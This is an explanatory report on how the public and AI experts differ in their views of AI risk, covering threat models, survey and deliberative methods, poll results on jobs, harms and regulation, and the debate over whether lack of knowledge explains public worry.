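# How public and expert views of AI risk differ, why they differ, and what follows for policy

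## Threat models and how they are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots can give false medical advice, biased hiring programs can turn away good applicants, and criminals can use AI to write more convincing fraud. Some researchers also fear that future systems will escape human control and cause human extinction. AI experts and the public often disagree about which of these dangers deserve attention, how likely they are and who would be to blame. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that in 2024, 51% of US adults but only 15% of AI experts felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Lawmakers hear from both groups, and a law that addresses one group's fears may do nothing about the other's.

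"The public" usually means people who don't specialize in AI, and researchers usually sample them from the adults of one country. "Experts" are people whose work or research concerns AI, but each study sets its own criteria for who qualifies, and views vary within both groups.

A figure such as 51% also doesn't show what people are concerned about, which could be losing a job or being scammed over the phone. To compare the public with experts properly, researchers need to examine each concern separately.

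### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a person's or group's account of what could cause harm, how, and to whom, how likely and severe the harm is, and who should prevent it. AI companies use the term in their safety frameworks, and according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the threat models differ between frameworks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide AI risk modelling into tracing the causes that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and severe each pathway is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also asked 272 AI experts who is most vulnerable and who is most responsible for acting. These questions matter because someone can accept an expert's whole account of how a harm would happen and still object to who has to deal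 with the result.

In March 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, warned about a scam that uses voice cloning. A criminal finds a short clip of a young man's voice online, clones it and phones his grandmother. Pretending to be her grandson, the criminal says he has wrecked the car, is in jail and needs money, preferably in a form that is hard to get back, such as gift cards or cryptocurrency. A retired teacher and a fraud analyst at a bank might both read this warning.

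| Part of the threat model | Retired teacher | Fraud analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A criminal with a voice-cloning program | The same |
| Route | A clip, a cloned voice, a panicked call, a payment | The same |
| Victims | Grandparents and other relatives | The same |
| Likelihood | High: two neighbours have had such calls | Low: a sliver of all reported fraud |
| Severity | She can no longer trust a familiar voice | The money lost |
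| Who should act | Firms that sell the cloning programs | Whoever picks up the phone |

The analyst can cite the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), in which victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams of this kind in 2025, out of $893 million for all complaints that mentioned AI and nearly $21 billion for internet crime as a whole. The teacher can answer that these totals include only what victims notice and report. The FBI thinks many victims do not realise how far AI is involved, because investment scams cost more than $8 billion and complaints that mentioned AI account for only $632 million of that. This inference is shaky, since the same gap would appear if most investment scams used no AI, but better counting could at least narrow the dispute over likelihood.

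Counting will not settle who should act. The FTC advised people not to trust the voice and to call the relative back on a number they know, which leaves the checking to the person called. Across most of 24 AI risks, the experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted gave affected members of the public minimal to moderate responsibility, and gave the most to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. On who should act, the teacher is closer to the expert panel than the analyst is. A poll asking how worried they are about AI scams might not show this difference, because both might well answer "somewhat".

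In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) sort such disputes by the kind of premise at issue. They used several language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and classed each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. In one pairing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about two causal questions, whether the gains will be concentrated among a few and whether the labour market will recover without government help. They also disagree about two questions of value, including whether the change is worth the loss of stability. Evidence could in principle settle the causal questions, but the value questions have to be negotiated. Speakers left unstated about 40% of their definitions and values, the premises that evidence is least able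 to settle, compared with less than 10% of their factual claims.

### The mental-models method

Researchers had worked out how to describe a threat model in full long before chatbots. In *Risk Communication* (2002), Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues set out a procedure they had tried on radon in homes, climate change, the electromagnetic fields around power lines and HIV/AIDS. They wanted to tell people what they needed to know about a danger and did not already know, so they had to find out what people believed.

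Researchers begin by mapping the experts' view. They ask what decisions the audience faces, then pool the relevant science in an influence diagram, a chart of factors joined by arrows. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), an essay by Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, explains that an arrow runs from one factor to another when knowing the first should change a prediction about the second. For example, knowing a patient's age should change the predicted outlook for COVID-19. A diagram of the voice-cloning scam might run from the amount of recorded speech online, through the quality of the clone and the grandmother's belief in it, to the payment. A separate arrow could join the bank's checks on unusual transfers to the money finally lost.

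Researchers next interview lay people, using questions open-ended enough for them to explain the danger in their own words. Once the researchers know which beliefs to include, they use questionnaires to learn how common those beliefs are. They write the questionnaire after the interviews because one written first could offer only the answers its writer had already thought of.

Then the researchers lay the two accounts side by side. In *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information*, a study of COVID-19 advice in Norway, they sorted the interview material under headings taken from the health authority's own messages, and made new headings for whatever did not fit. A comparison of this kind turns up three sorts of difference:

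- **Something missing.** Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil. People whom the method's developers interviewed took it for a lasting contaminant, like toxic waste, and did not know that householders can readily fix the problem.
- **Something wrong.** Ann Bostrom, one of the method's developers, in *Risk Perceptions* (1997), describes a common belief that getting rid of spray cans would do much to stop global warming. An error like this can win support for measures that do not work.
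- **Something added.** In Kenya, food-safety experts favoured a chemical dip to disinfect poultry carcasses. Consumers did not want the treated meat because they feared the chemical, and the experts had not known it.

In the Kenyan case, the experts' diagram was missing a factor. The Issues in Science and Technology essay recommends adding that factor to the diagram and, if necessary, bringing in scientists who understand it.

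Bostrom acknowledges that this method can't easily distinguish misconceptions from disagreements. Some people report that they can feel the field when they walk under a power line. Very strong fields do cause physical sensations, but people rarely encounter them in daily life, so she judges that this is probably a misconception. Her judgment relies on settled physics, and AI has no equivalent. Koçak and colleagues compared two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who agree on the present state of the technology and both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. A lay belief that seems wrong when compared with one expert's diagram could be a main arrow in the other's, so a fair comparison for AI would need several expert diagrams.

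Most surveys about AI record only how concerned people are about each harm on a list. Some go further. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), members of the public and academic experts rated the same statements about AI's future for likelihood, risk, benefit and value. These ratings cover two parts of a threat model, but not the route or the duty to act. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) gave AI researchers a list and an open question about what worried them most, then sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. An open question can reveal harms missing from the list, but few people write out a whole threat model in a survey response.

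### Five instruments

**Public surveys** measure how widespread an opinion is. The best ones use a probability sample, in which nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, rather than an opt-in panel that anyone can join. Pew Research Center, for example, surveyed 5,410 US adults recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the adult population by education, party and other traits. Such a sample supports conclusions about the whole country, but surveys seldom reveal the reasoning behind an answer. The worry people express when asked about AI also differs from salience, which is how high AI ranks among their priorities.

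**Expert surveys** have no register of AI experts from which to draw a sample. Pew Research Center invited authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences and got 1,013 replies from people living in the United States. It left the replies unweighted and warned that they represent only those who responded. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 authors of recent AI papers around the world, some of them social scientists or researchers who apply AI in other fields. About 7.6% responded, and the analysis covers 4,260 of them. Both surveys can show that experts are divided, and along what lines, but not what share of all AI experts hold a view. Differences between the two surveys' results may be due to whom the researchers invited.

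**Probabilistic expert elicitation** collects experts' numerical judgments on questions that researchers cannot yet answer with data. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval under a four-step protocol meant to reduce overconfidence. Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers over several rounds. Their experts distributed probability across five levels of harm, the highest starting at, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

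Comparing people's probability estimates can reveal that they disagree, but not why. Before a meeting in 2005, researchers asked public health and technology experts how likely the bird flu virus H5N1 was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that most public health experts answered around 10% and that the technology experts, who were laymen on this subject, gave higher estimates. The figures do not show what the technology experts were picturing. Saeri and colleagues concede that two of their experts could likewise reach the same level of harm by imagining different causal pathways. O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking researchers for the probability of catastrophe credits them with privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. This objection is strong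 against a survey that collects one number per person, but weaker against a study that records intervals and written reasons.

**The deliberative poll** measures how opinions change when people have time and information. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers poll a random sample, send participants balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to competing experts, and then repeat the original questions. The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Deliberative Polling®* argues that ordinary polls catch only surface impressions, because most people have little reason to study an issue closely. Stanford presents the changed answers as the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed. That claim is hypothetical, and its reliability depends on the quality of the briefing. The before-and-after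 figures do not by themselves separate the effect of new facts from that of the discussion, and Involve's *Deliberative polling* lists as a weakness that the method may not show people's reasons.

**A citizens' assembly** produces written recommendations instead of percentages. Organizers randomly select a roughly representative group, whose members spend several days learning about an issue and discussing it before they write. Assemblies are well suited to the questions in a threat model that surveys handle worst: who should act, and who should bear how much of the burden. They are too small to measure national opinion, and their conclusions can depend heavily on how the organizers framed the task and which witnesses they called.

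### Four explanations of the difference

There are four possible explanations for why the public and experts so often give different answers. More than one can be true at once, and they concern different parts of the threat model.

The first explanation is that the public sees AI differently because it knows less about how AI works and what it can do. The familiar version is the deficit model, which holds that worry about a technology comes mainly from lack of knowledge and would shrink with education. This explanation would gain support if people who learned more about AI moved towards experts' views of causes and likelihoods, and if knowledge still made a difference among people of similar age, politics and schooling. O'Donovan and colleagues call it flawed, citing social research on other technologies. That research is a reason for doubt, but the explanation still needs to be tested on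 AI.

Another explanation is that people who accept the same facts may weigh the harms differently because their values differ. For instance, some may mind a risk more if others impose it on them than if they choose it. Evidence for this would be a gap that persists between people who give the same estimates of likelihood and damage.

A third possibility is that the public doubts that the companies and governments in charge of AI will control it competently or honestly. If so, worry should correlate more strongly with trust in those institutions than with beliefs about the technology, and it should change when a different institution runs the same system.

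Finally, part of the difference may come from who was surveyed and how the questions were worded. If so, the gap should shrink, or even reverse, when comparable samples of both groups answer identical questions, or when respondents answer an open question instead of choosing from a list.

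## Where the public and experts agree and where they differ

In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked US adults how AI would affect the country over the next 20 years, and 17% expected a positive effect. Among the conference authors and presenters who answered the same question that year, 56% did. But only 35% of adults expected a negative effect, compared with 15% of the experts. Another 33% of adults expected good and bad in equal measure, and 16% were unsure. Much of the gap in optimism therefore comes from people who are unsure or who expect the good and bad effects to balance.

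### Expected benefits

Pew Research Center also asked about AI's effect on ten areas of life, and in all ten a larger share of experts than of the public expected it to be positive. The widest gaps were over how people do their jobs (73% of experts, 23% of the public) and the economy (69% and 21%). The public was most hopeful about medical care, where 44% expected a positive effect, compared with 84% of experts. The two groups gave similar answers about elections, where 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect and at least half of each group expected harm.

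Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used these figures to make the much-repeated claim that experts and the US public hold different views of almost every aspect of AI's future, and agree only that elections and personal relationships will suffer. This is a fair description of the two groups' hopes, since the report ranked the ten areas by the share of people expecting a positive effect, but it describes their fears poorly, as the answers about specific harms show. The headline of The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) went further, but the figures include only one survey of experts, which Pew conducted in 2024, so they can't show whether the gap is widening. The share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI did rise, from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to about half from 2023 onward.

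British data show the same gap over benefits. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers around the world questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of UK adults. In the UK survey, 36% of the public thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, against 28% of the public. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the researchers saw more benefit than risk and 33% saw the two as roughly equal, and that the benefits they chose most often were access to education (75%) and easier jobs (72%). The comparison is loose because one sample was worldwide and the other covered a single country, and the surveys were a year apart. But O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial divergence between their UK-based researchers and the rest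 on any major issue.

A much smaller survey from 2025 also found that the public viewed AI more negatively than experts did. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Participants were recruited through email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the percentages do not represent any country. In this sample, 56% of the public and 21% of the practitioners thought that AI brought no net benefit in any of the areas listed. The practitioners were considerably less positive than the experts in the American survey. Among them, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative and 51% expected its future effect to be negative, compared with 83% and 77% of the public.

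Many experts who are optimistic about AI also see high risks. In *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard grouped members of the public and scientists who had published AI-related research by how likely they thought various risks and benefits were. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, was ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Only 9.5% of the scientists were sceptical and 0.2% indifferent, compared with 25.3% and 3.1% of the public. About a fifth of the scientists were positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. The largest public group, 45.9%, fell into a category for ambiguous views.

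The sizes of such groups depend on where a statistical model draws the lines. An earlier version of the analysis, Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, classed 21% of the scientists and 33% of the public as sceptical, far more of the scientists than in the later paper. The average ratings behind the groups are easier to trust. On a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain), scientists gave an average of 5.2 to AI strengthening the US economy, and the public gave 3.7. For improving people's health the averages were 5.3 and 4.0. The risks look quite different:

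- giving some people too much power: 5.2 for scientists, 5.1 for the public
- displacing workers by automating their jobs: 5.0 and 5.1
- threatening personal liberties: 4.6 and 4.6
- worsening inequalities in society: 4.5 and 4.3

The public gave its ratings in early 2020 and the scientists gave theirs in 2022, so neither group was reacting to ChatGPT. They already disagreed about what AI was good for but feared much the same things.

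More recent data suggest that the scientists' ambivalence is still uncommon among the public. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of US adults rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high, but only 15% gave a high rating to both.

### The list of harms

Pew Research Center asked both groups how concerned they were about seven possible harms, and counted people as highly concerned if they answered "extremely" or "very". Seventy percent of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. The public was more worried than experts about impersonation and the misuse of personal information, but these two harms and inaccurate information were the top three concerns in both groups, in a different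 order.

O'Donovan and colleagues found almost the same thing with different respondents and a different list. UK adults and AI researchers agreed on the three most common concerns, which were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Tech Brew gives the researchers' figures as 77%, 65% and 59%. The researchers' fourth most common concern was reduced social interaction, while the public's was worse customer service, perhaps because people encounter AI mostly when they contact companies.

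In the table, the rows marked "highly concerned" show the American results from Pew Research Center, and the rows marked "negative by 2040" come from Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University. The Elon centre asked a representative sample of US adults and a set of technology experts whether AI's effect by 2040 would be more negative than positive. It describes its canvass of experts as non-scientific.

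| Threat | Answer counted | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Highly concerned | 78% | 65% |
| Misuse of personal information | Highly concerned | about 70% | about 60% |
| Inaccurate information | Highly concerned | 66% | 70% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | Highly concerned | 58% | 52% |
| Less connection between people | Highly concerned | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | Highly concerned | 56% | 25% |
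| Bias in AI's decisions | Highly concerned | 55% | 55% |
| Privacy | Negative by 2040 | 66% | 79% |
| Employment opportunities | Negative by 2040 | 55% | 43% |
| Politics and elections | Negative by 2040 | 51% | 67% |
| Relationships with others | Negative by 2040 | 46% | 46% |
| Basic human rights | Negative by 2040 | 41% | 54% |
| Civility in society | Negative by 2040 | 40% | 52% |
| Wealth inequality | Negative by 2040 | 37% | 70% |

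In the Elon rows, experts are more worried than the public on most subjects, which is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI makes people relaxed about it. The largest difference, 33 points, is on wealth inequality, which was not one of Pew's seven harms. Someone can expect AI to enrich a country and also expect a few people to keep most of the money. A large majority of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed worried that AI would benefit some members of the public more than others. But scientists and the public rated the risk to equality almost identically in Bao's data, so the size of Elon's difference may depend heavily on who answered its canvass.

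Imagining the Digital Future also concludes that experts worry more than the public about AI's effect on people's relationships, but its published lists give 46% for both groups. In Pew's figures on human connection, the public is more worried by 20 points. The safest reading is that experts are no more worried than the public.

### What researchers write without a list

Two groups can look alike simply because both have to choose from the same list of harms. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which let them name anything. The team tried sorting the answers with software, found the results unhelpful, and sorted them by hand, giving each answer up to three categories. Karanam, a member of the team, acknowledges that the categories involved subjective judgment.

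No single worry dominated the answers. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Bias made up 4.5% and privacy 4.0%. Fraud, counted separately, made up only 0.9%, although 59% of researchers had picked cybercrime from the list. Some of the answers about malicious use must have referred to crime, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But people can also pick a harm from a list even if they would never think to name it as their greatest worry.

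In their written answers, some researchers traced the danger to what ordinary people believe about AI. About 5% of researchers worried most about people misunderstanding AI, and another 5% about hype. One wanted people to have a general idea of how AI works, as they do of a washing machine or a car. A survey designed for the public would be unlikely to list these concerns, and it would miss them if it treated people only as possible victims.

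Existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss, was the main worry in 3.4% of researchers' answers. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that long-term dangers get in debates on AI safety. The figure does show that few researchers put extinction first, but it depends on how answers are categorized. Separate categories cover aligning AI with human values and keeping control of it (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding them all would bring the total to as much as 12%. The answers also don't show how probable researchers think the other dangers are, because the question was only about their greatest worry.

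### Jobs

Job loss divided the public and experts more than any of the other six harms in Pew Research Center's surveys. Fifty-six percent of the public and 25% of experts were highly concerned about it, while 13% of the public and 40% of experts were not too concerned or not concerned at all. Sixty-four percent of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. A third of experts thought it would not make much difference, and 19% expected more jobs, compared with 5% of the public.

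Whether experts or the public were more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs varied across the ten occupations they were asked about. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers. The groups were also close on journalists (59% of the public, 60% of experts) and software engineers (48% and 50%), and slightly less close on factory workers (67% and 60%). Experts were much more pessimistic about truck drivers (62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public) and lawyers (38% compared with 23%). The public was more likely to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors, by 10 to 12 points.

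The public and experts probably disagree about truck drivers because they view the technology differently. When asked about AI as it was in 2024, 51% of experts but only 19% of the public thought it would drive people around better than a professional driver. Better information about self-driving vehicles would make the public more worried about jobs. Experts also expect AI to spread through workplaces faster than the public does. According to Stanford HAI, experts forecast that AI will assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the public estimates 10%.

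So experts expect about as much displacement as the public does in many occupations, and they expect the technology to spread faster, but fewer of them expect the total number of jobs to fall. These answers are consistent if experts believe that new work will replace much of the old. Bao's ratings fit this reading, since scientists and the public thought it equally likely that AI would displace workers. Some experts plainly don't believe that new work will make up for the losses, including one who told Pew Research Center that AI might be creating 10 jobs while taking away 1,000, and wondered what truck drivers were going to do. Sam Altman and Ray Dalio also disagreed about whether the labour market would recover on its own.

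Even if total employment recovered completely, people could still disagree about the harm to workers. If a 55-year-old truck driver loses a job and a 25-year-old elsewhere finds one, the national job count doesn't change, but the driver is still out of work. The surveys covered total jobs and worry, but not what respondents thought would happen to individual workers, so they can't show how much of the gap between the public and experts comes from predictions and how much from sympathy or self-interest.

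### Who should act

The public and experts have similar views on regulation. Pew Research Center found that 58% of the public and 56% of experts were more concerned that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Experts were somewhat more likely to fear too much regulation (28% versus 21%), and more of the public was unsure. Majorities of both Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) feared that the government would do too little.

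Sixty-two percent of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% of the public and 55% of experts lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Similar shares of the public (55%) and experts (57%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. But 38% of experts were already comfortable with the control they had, while only 19% of the public was comfortable and a quarter could not say.

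Two thirds of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Nearly a quarter of the written answers, however, mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which are all problems that arise from how people use AI. A researcher can hold both views, but they lead to different laws. If someone used an AI program to commit fraud, a law that focused on users would punish the fraudster, while a law that held creators responsible would also pursue the company that made the program.

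Surveys conflict on whether AI companies should need permission to train their models on other people's work. In the survey by Loakman and Lin, 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent. Only 4% of the public supported it, compared with 31% of practitioners. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers would require the creator's explicit permission, compared with 37% of the UK public in an earlier poll. This apparent reversal is mostly due to the 25% of the UK public who answered "don't know". Excluding them, about half of the public wanted explicit permission, much the same as the researchers. Loakman and Lin's respondents were few and volunteered through the internet, so the larger surveys deserve more weight, and they suggest little difference between the public and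 researchers.

### Divisions among experts

Experts' average responses hide some wide disagreements, the widest of which in the Pew Research Center data is between men and women. Among experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Among the public, the figures were 22% of men and 12% of women. Female experts were therefore closer to the public as a whole than to their male colleagues. They were also less likely than male experts to expect AI to benefit them personally (64% against 81%) and far more worried about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information. Male and female experts had similar views on job loss and impersonation.

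This affects the headline comparison because the experts who replied were mostly men. If men and women had counted equally, about 50% of experts would have expected a positive effect, instead of 56%. That is still almost three times the public's 17%, so gender explains only part of the gap between experts and the public.

Where experts work is more closely related to their trust in companies than to their general optimism about AI. In the surveys by Pew Research Center, 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private firms. The two groups differed much less in their doubts about government (56% and 48%) and in their expectation that AI would benefit the country (55% and 63%). People inside companies may know of safeguards that outsiders do not see, or they may be reluctant to think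 badly of their employer. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

Researchers' worries about AI also vary with their beliefs about its future, so there is no single expert view for the public to adopt. About half of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks, was inevitable, and about a quarter disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry and 2% named hype, meaning that people overestimate what AI can already do. Among those who disagreed, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype.

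### Personal stakes

Experts and the public differ even more about how AI will affect them personally than about how it will affect the country. Seventy-six percent of the experts surveyed by Pew Research Center thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them, and 15% thought the reverse. Among the public, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected harm and 33% were unsure. The experts have some grounds for confidence because they work in AI. An accountant or illustrator who expects harm may be judging their own situation just as sensibly.

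The public was also less willing to let AI make decisions. Only 13% thought they would ever trust it to make important decisions for them, compared with 51% of experts. In a 2025 Elon University survey reported by Stanford HAI, 48% of US adults and 30% of experts expected AI to harm people's ability to make decisions by 2035, and 51% of adults and 34% of experts expected it to harm social and emotional intelligence. The two groups agreed more closely on mental well-being, which just over half of each expected AI to harm.

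Experts do not seem to think AI will improve every part of life. Nearly three quarters of the experts surveyed by Pew Research Center thought it extremely or very likely to make people more productive, but only 22% thought it likely to make them happier. For the public, the figures were 17% and 6%. The public was more likely than experts to expect "major harm to humans" within 20 years (35% to 20%). The question did not specify the kind of harm, so respondents may have had in mind anything from mass unemployment to extinction.

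The public and experts largely agree on what could go wrong with AI, and both want the government to do more about it. They differ mainly over what happens to people afterwards: whether displaced workers will find other jobs, whether the gains will be large enough to make up for the damage, and whether the respondents themselves will receive any of those gains. The public already names most of the dangers that experts do, so ignorance of the dangers cannot explain much of this difference. If a lack of information does explain it, the missing information would have to be about AI's benefits or how widely they will be shared.

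## The view that the public lacks information

More than half of Americans say they know little about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 US adults, 34% said they knew "just some" about it and 19% "hardly anything". Many people are also unsure about its effects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of US adults. In the spring survey, 30% were not sure how AI would affect competition with China. A third of respondents could not say whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI.

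The deficit model attributes worry about a technology to a lack of knowledge. Since the public and experts fear much the same things, the strongest version of the model holds that the public has heard about the harms of AI but not the benefits. Someone who has never used AI may know it only from reports of scams and layoffs, while someone who works with it also sees it detect a tumour or fix a program. If that is right, giving people more information should raise their hopes and leave their fears roughly unchanged.

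Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Norway. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, an overview of a research project that has followed Norwegian opinion since 2018, reports that citizens' knowledge of AI and support for its use in government have grown together over the years. The project also surveyed 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. The administrators rated their own knowledge highest, expected the most improvement in public services and gave the most support to using AI to decide where refugees should settle. Citizens rated their knowledge lowest and were the most sceptical. But administrators would use the software while citizens lived with its decisions, so a difference in interests would produce the same ranking.

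### Knowledge and attitudes in other sciences

Social scientists were debating the deficit model long before chatbots existed. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, published in 2008 by Nick Allum, Patrick Sturgis and colleagues, combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. As the deficit model predicts, people who knew more scientific facts tended to view science more favourably, even after the team allowed for other differences between them, but the correlation was small. It varied little between cultures and more between fields of science and technology, so its strength in one field is a poor guide to its strength in another.

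In 2012, Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues published *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, which tested about 1,500 US adults on scientific facts and on reasoning with numbers. The people with the best scores were, on average, slightly less worried about climate change than everyone else. If ignorance explained indifference, they should have been the most worried. They were also the most divided. Higher scores went with a little more concern among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, and with less concern among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who reason well are also good at finding reasons for what their own side already believes.

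This result may not carry over to AI, which does not yet divide Americans as climate change does. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. The parties differed much more on regulation, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thinking the government had done too little to regulate AI. If the parties come to oppose each other on regulation, teaching people about AI could widen the divide.

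### Rising use and falling enthusiasm

Americans have recently become both more likely to use AI and more pessimistic about it. Quinnipiac University polls found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who volunteered that they had never used it fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% for their daily lives and from 54% to 64% for education. The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, while trust in AI-generated information hardly changed.

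Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar pattern for self-rated knowledge. In 2026, 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% two years earlier, while the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39%. But that share was 40% in 2023, so opinion improved for a while and then fell back. Answers to Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement shifted sharply between 2022 and 2023 and have changed little since. Neither trend looks like a steady decline in opinion following a steady rise in use.

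Although AI use has risen overall, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month went up from 16% to 21% between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys in 2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed.

Gallup also found that Americans have learned something about what AI can do. Fewer now think it performs worse than people at driving a car (down seven points since 2023), giving financial advice (down six) or providing medical advice (down five). Most of those who changed their minds now think it does about as well as a person. Experts would probably call that a correction. But the share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs has also risen, to 79%. As with truck drivers' jobs, better information about what AI can do may give people more reason to worry.

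None of this proves that using AI turns people against it. AI systems, employers' plans for them and the news about both changed during these years, and opinion might have worsened even more if fewer people had tried the products. National averages also don't show whose opinions changed, so the people who started using AI in 2025 may not be the people who came to dislike it.

### Heavy users and non-users

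The deficit model finds more support when users are compared with non-users at a single point in time. Annenberg grouped its respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month: never, up to "a few times", or many times to almost every day. It asked about medical research in February and March 2026 and asked the other questions in June and July.

| Answer | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
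|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Negative for education | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Opposes a new data centre nearby | 64% | 60% | 60% |

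Heavy users of AI are much more hopeful than people who never use it about medicine and the country as a whole, but just as worried about jobs and privacy. In this they are a little like the experts in the earlier surveys. Even so, they are evenly split on whether AI will be good or bad for the United States, and most want more regulation.

Quinnipiac University's respondents show a similar pattern when grouped by how much they say they know about AI. Of those who said they knew a great deal, 44% were excited about AI, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But 50% of the first group were also "very concerned", compared with 31% of the second. The two groups were fairly close in expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life (54% of the first and 61% of the second). They differed more in expecting more good than harm (40% and 22%), partly because fewer of the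 first group had no opinion. The first group was, if anything, more pessimistic about education. It was also far more likely to think that the people leading AI development do not represent its interests (64% against 29%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing more about AI leads to trust.

The link in the table between using AI and being hopeful about it could run in either direction. Use may make people hopeful, but people who expect AI to help them also have a reason to use it, and people who find it sinister have a reason to stay away. Income may also affect both. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 62% of workers in households earning over $200,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% of those in households earning under $50,000. People in the richer households were also twice as likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives (52% against 26%). A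 well-paid consultant may like AI because it writes her slides or because she isn't afraid of being replaced, and we can't tell which from the poll.

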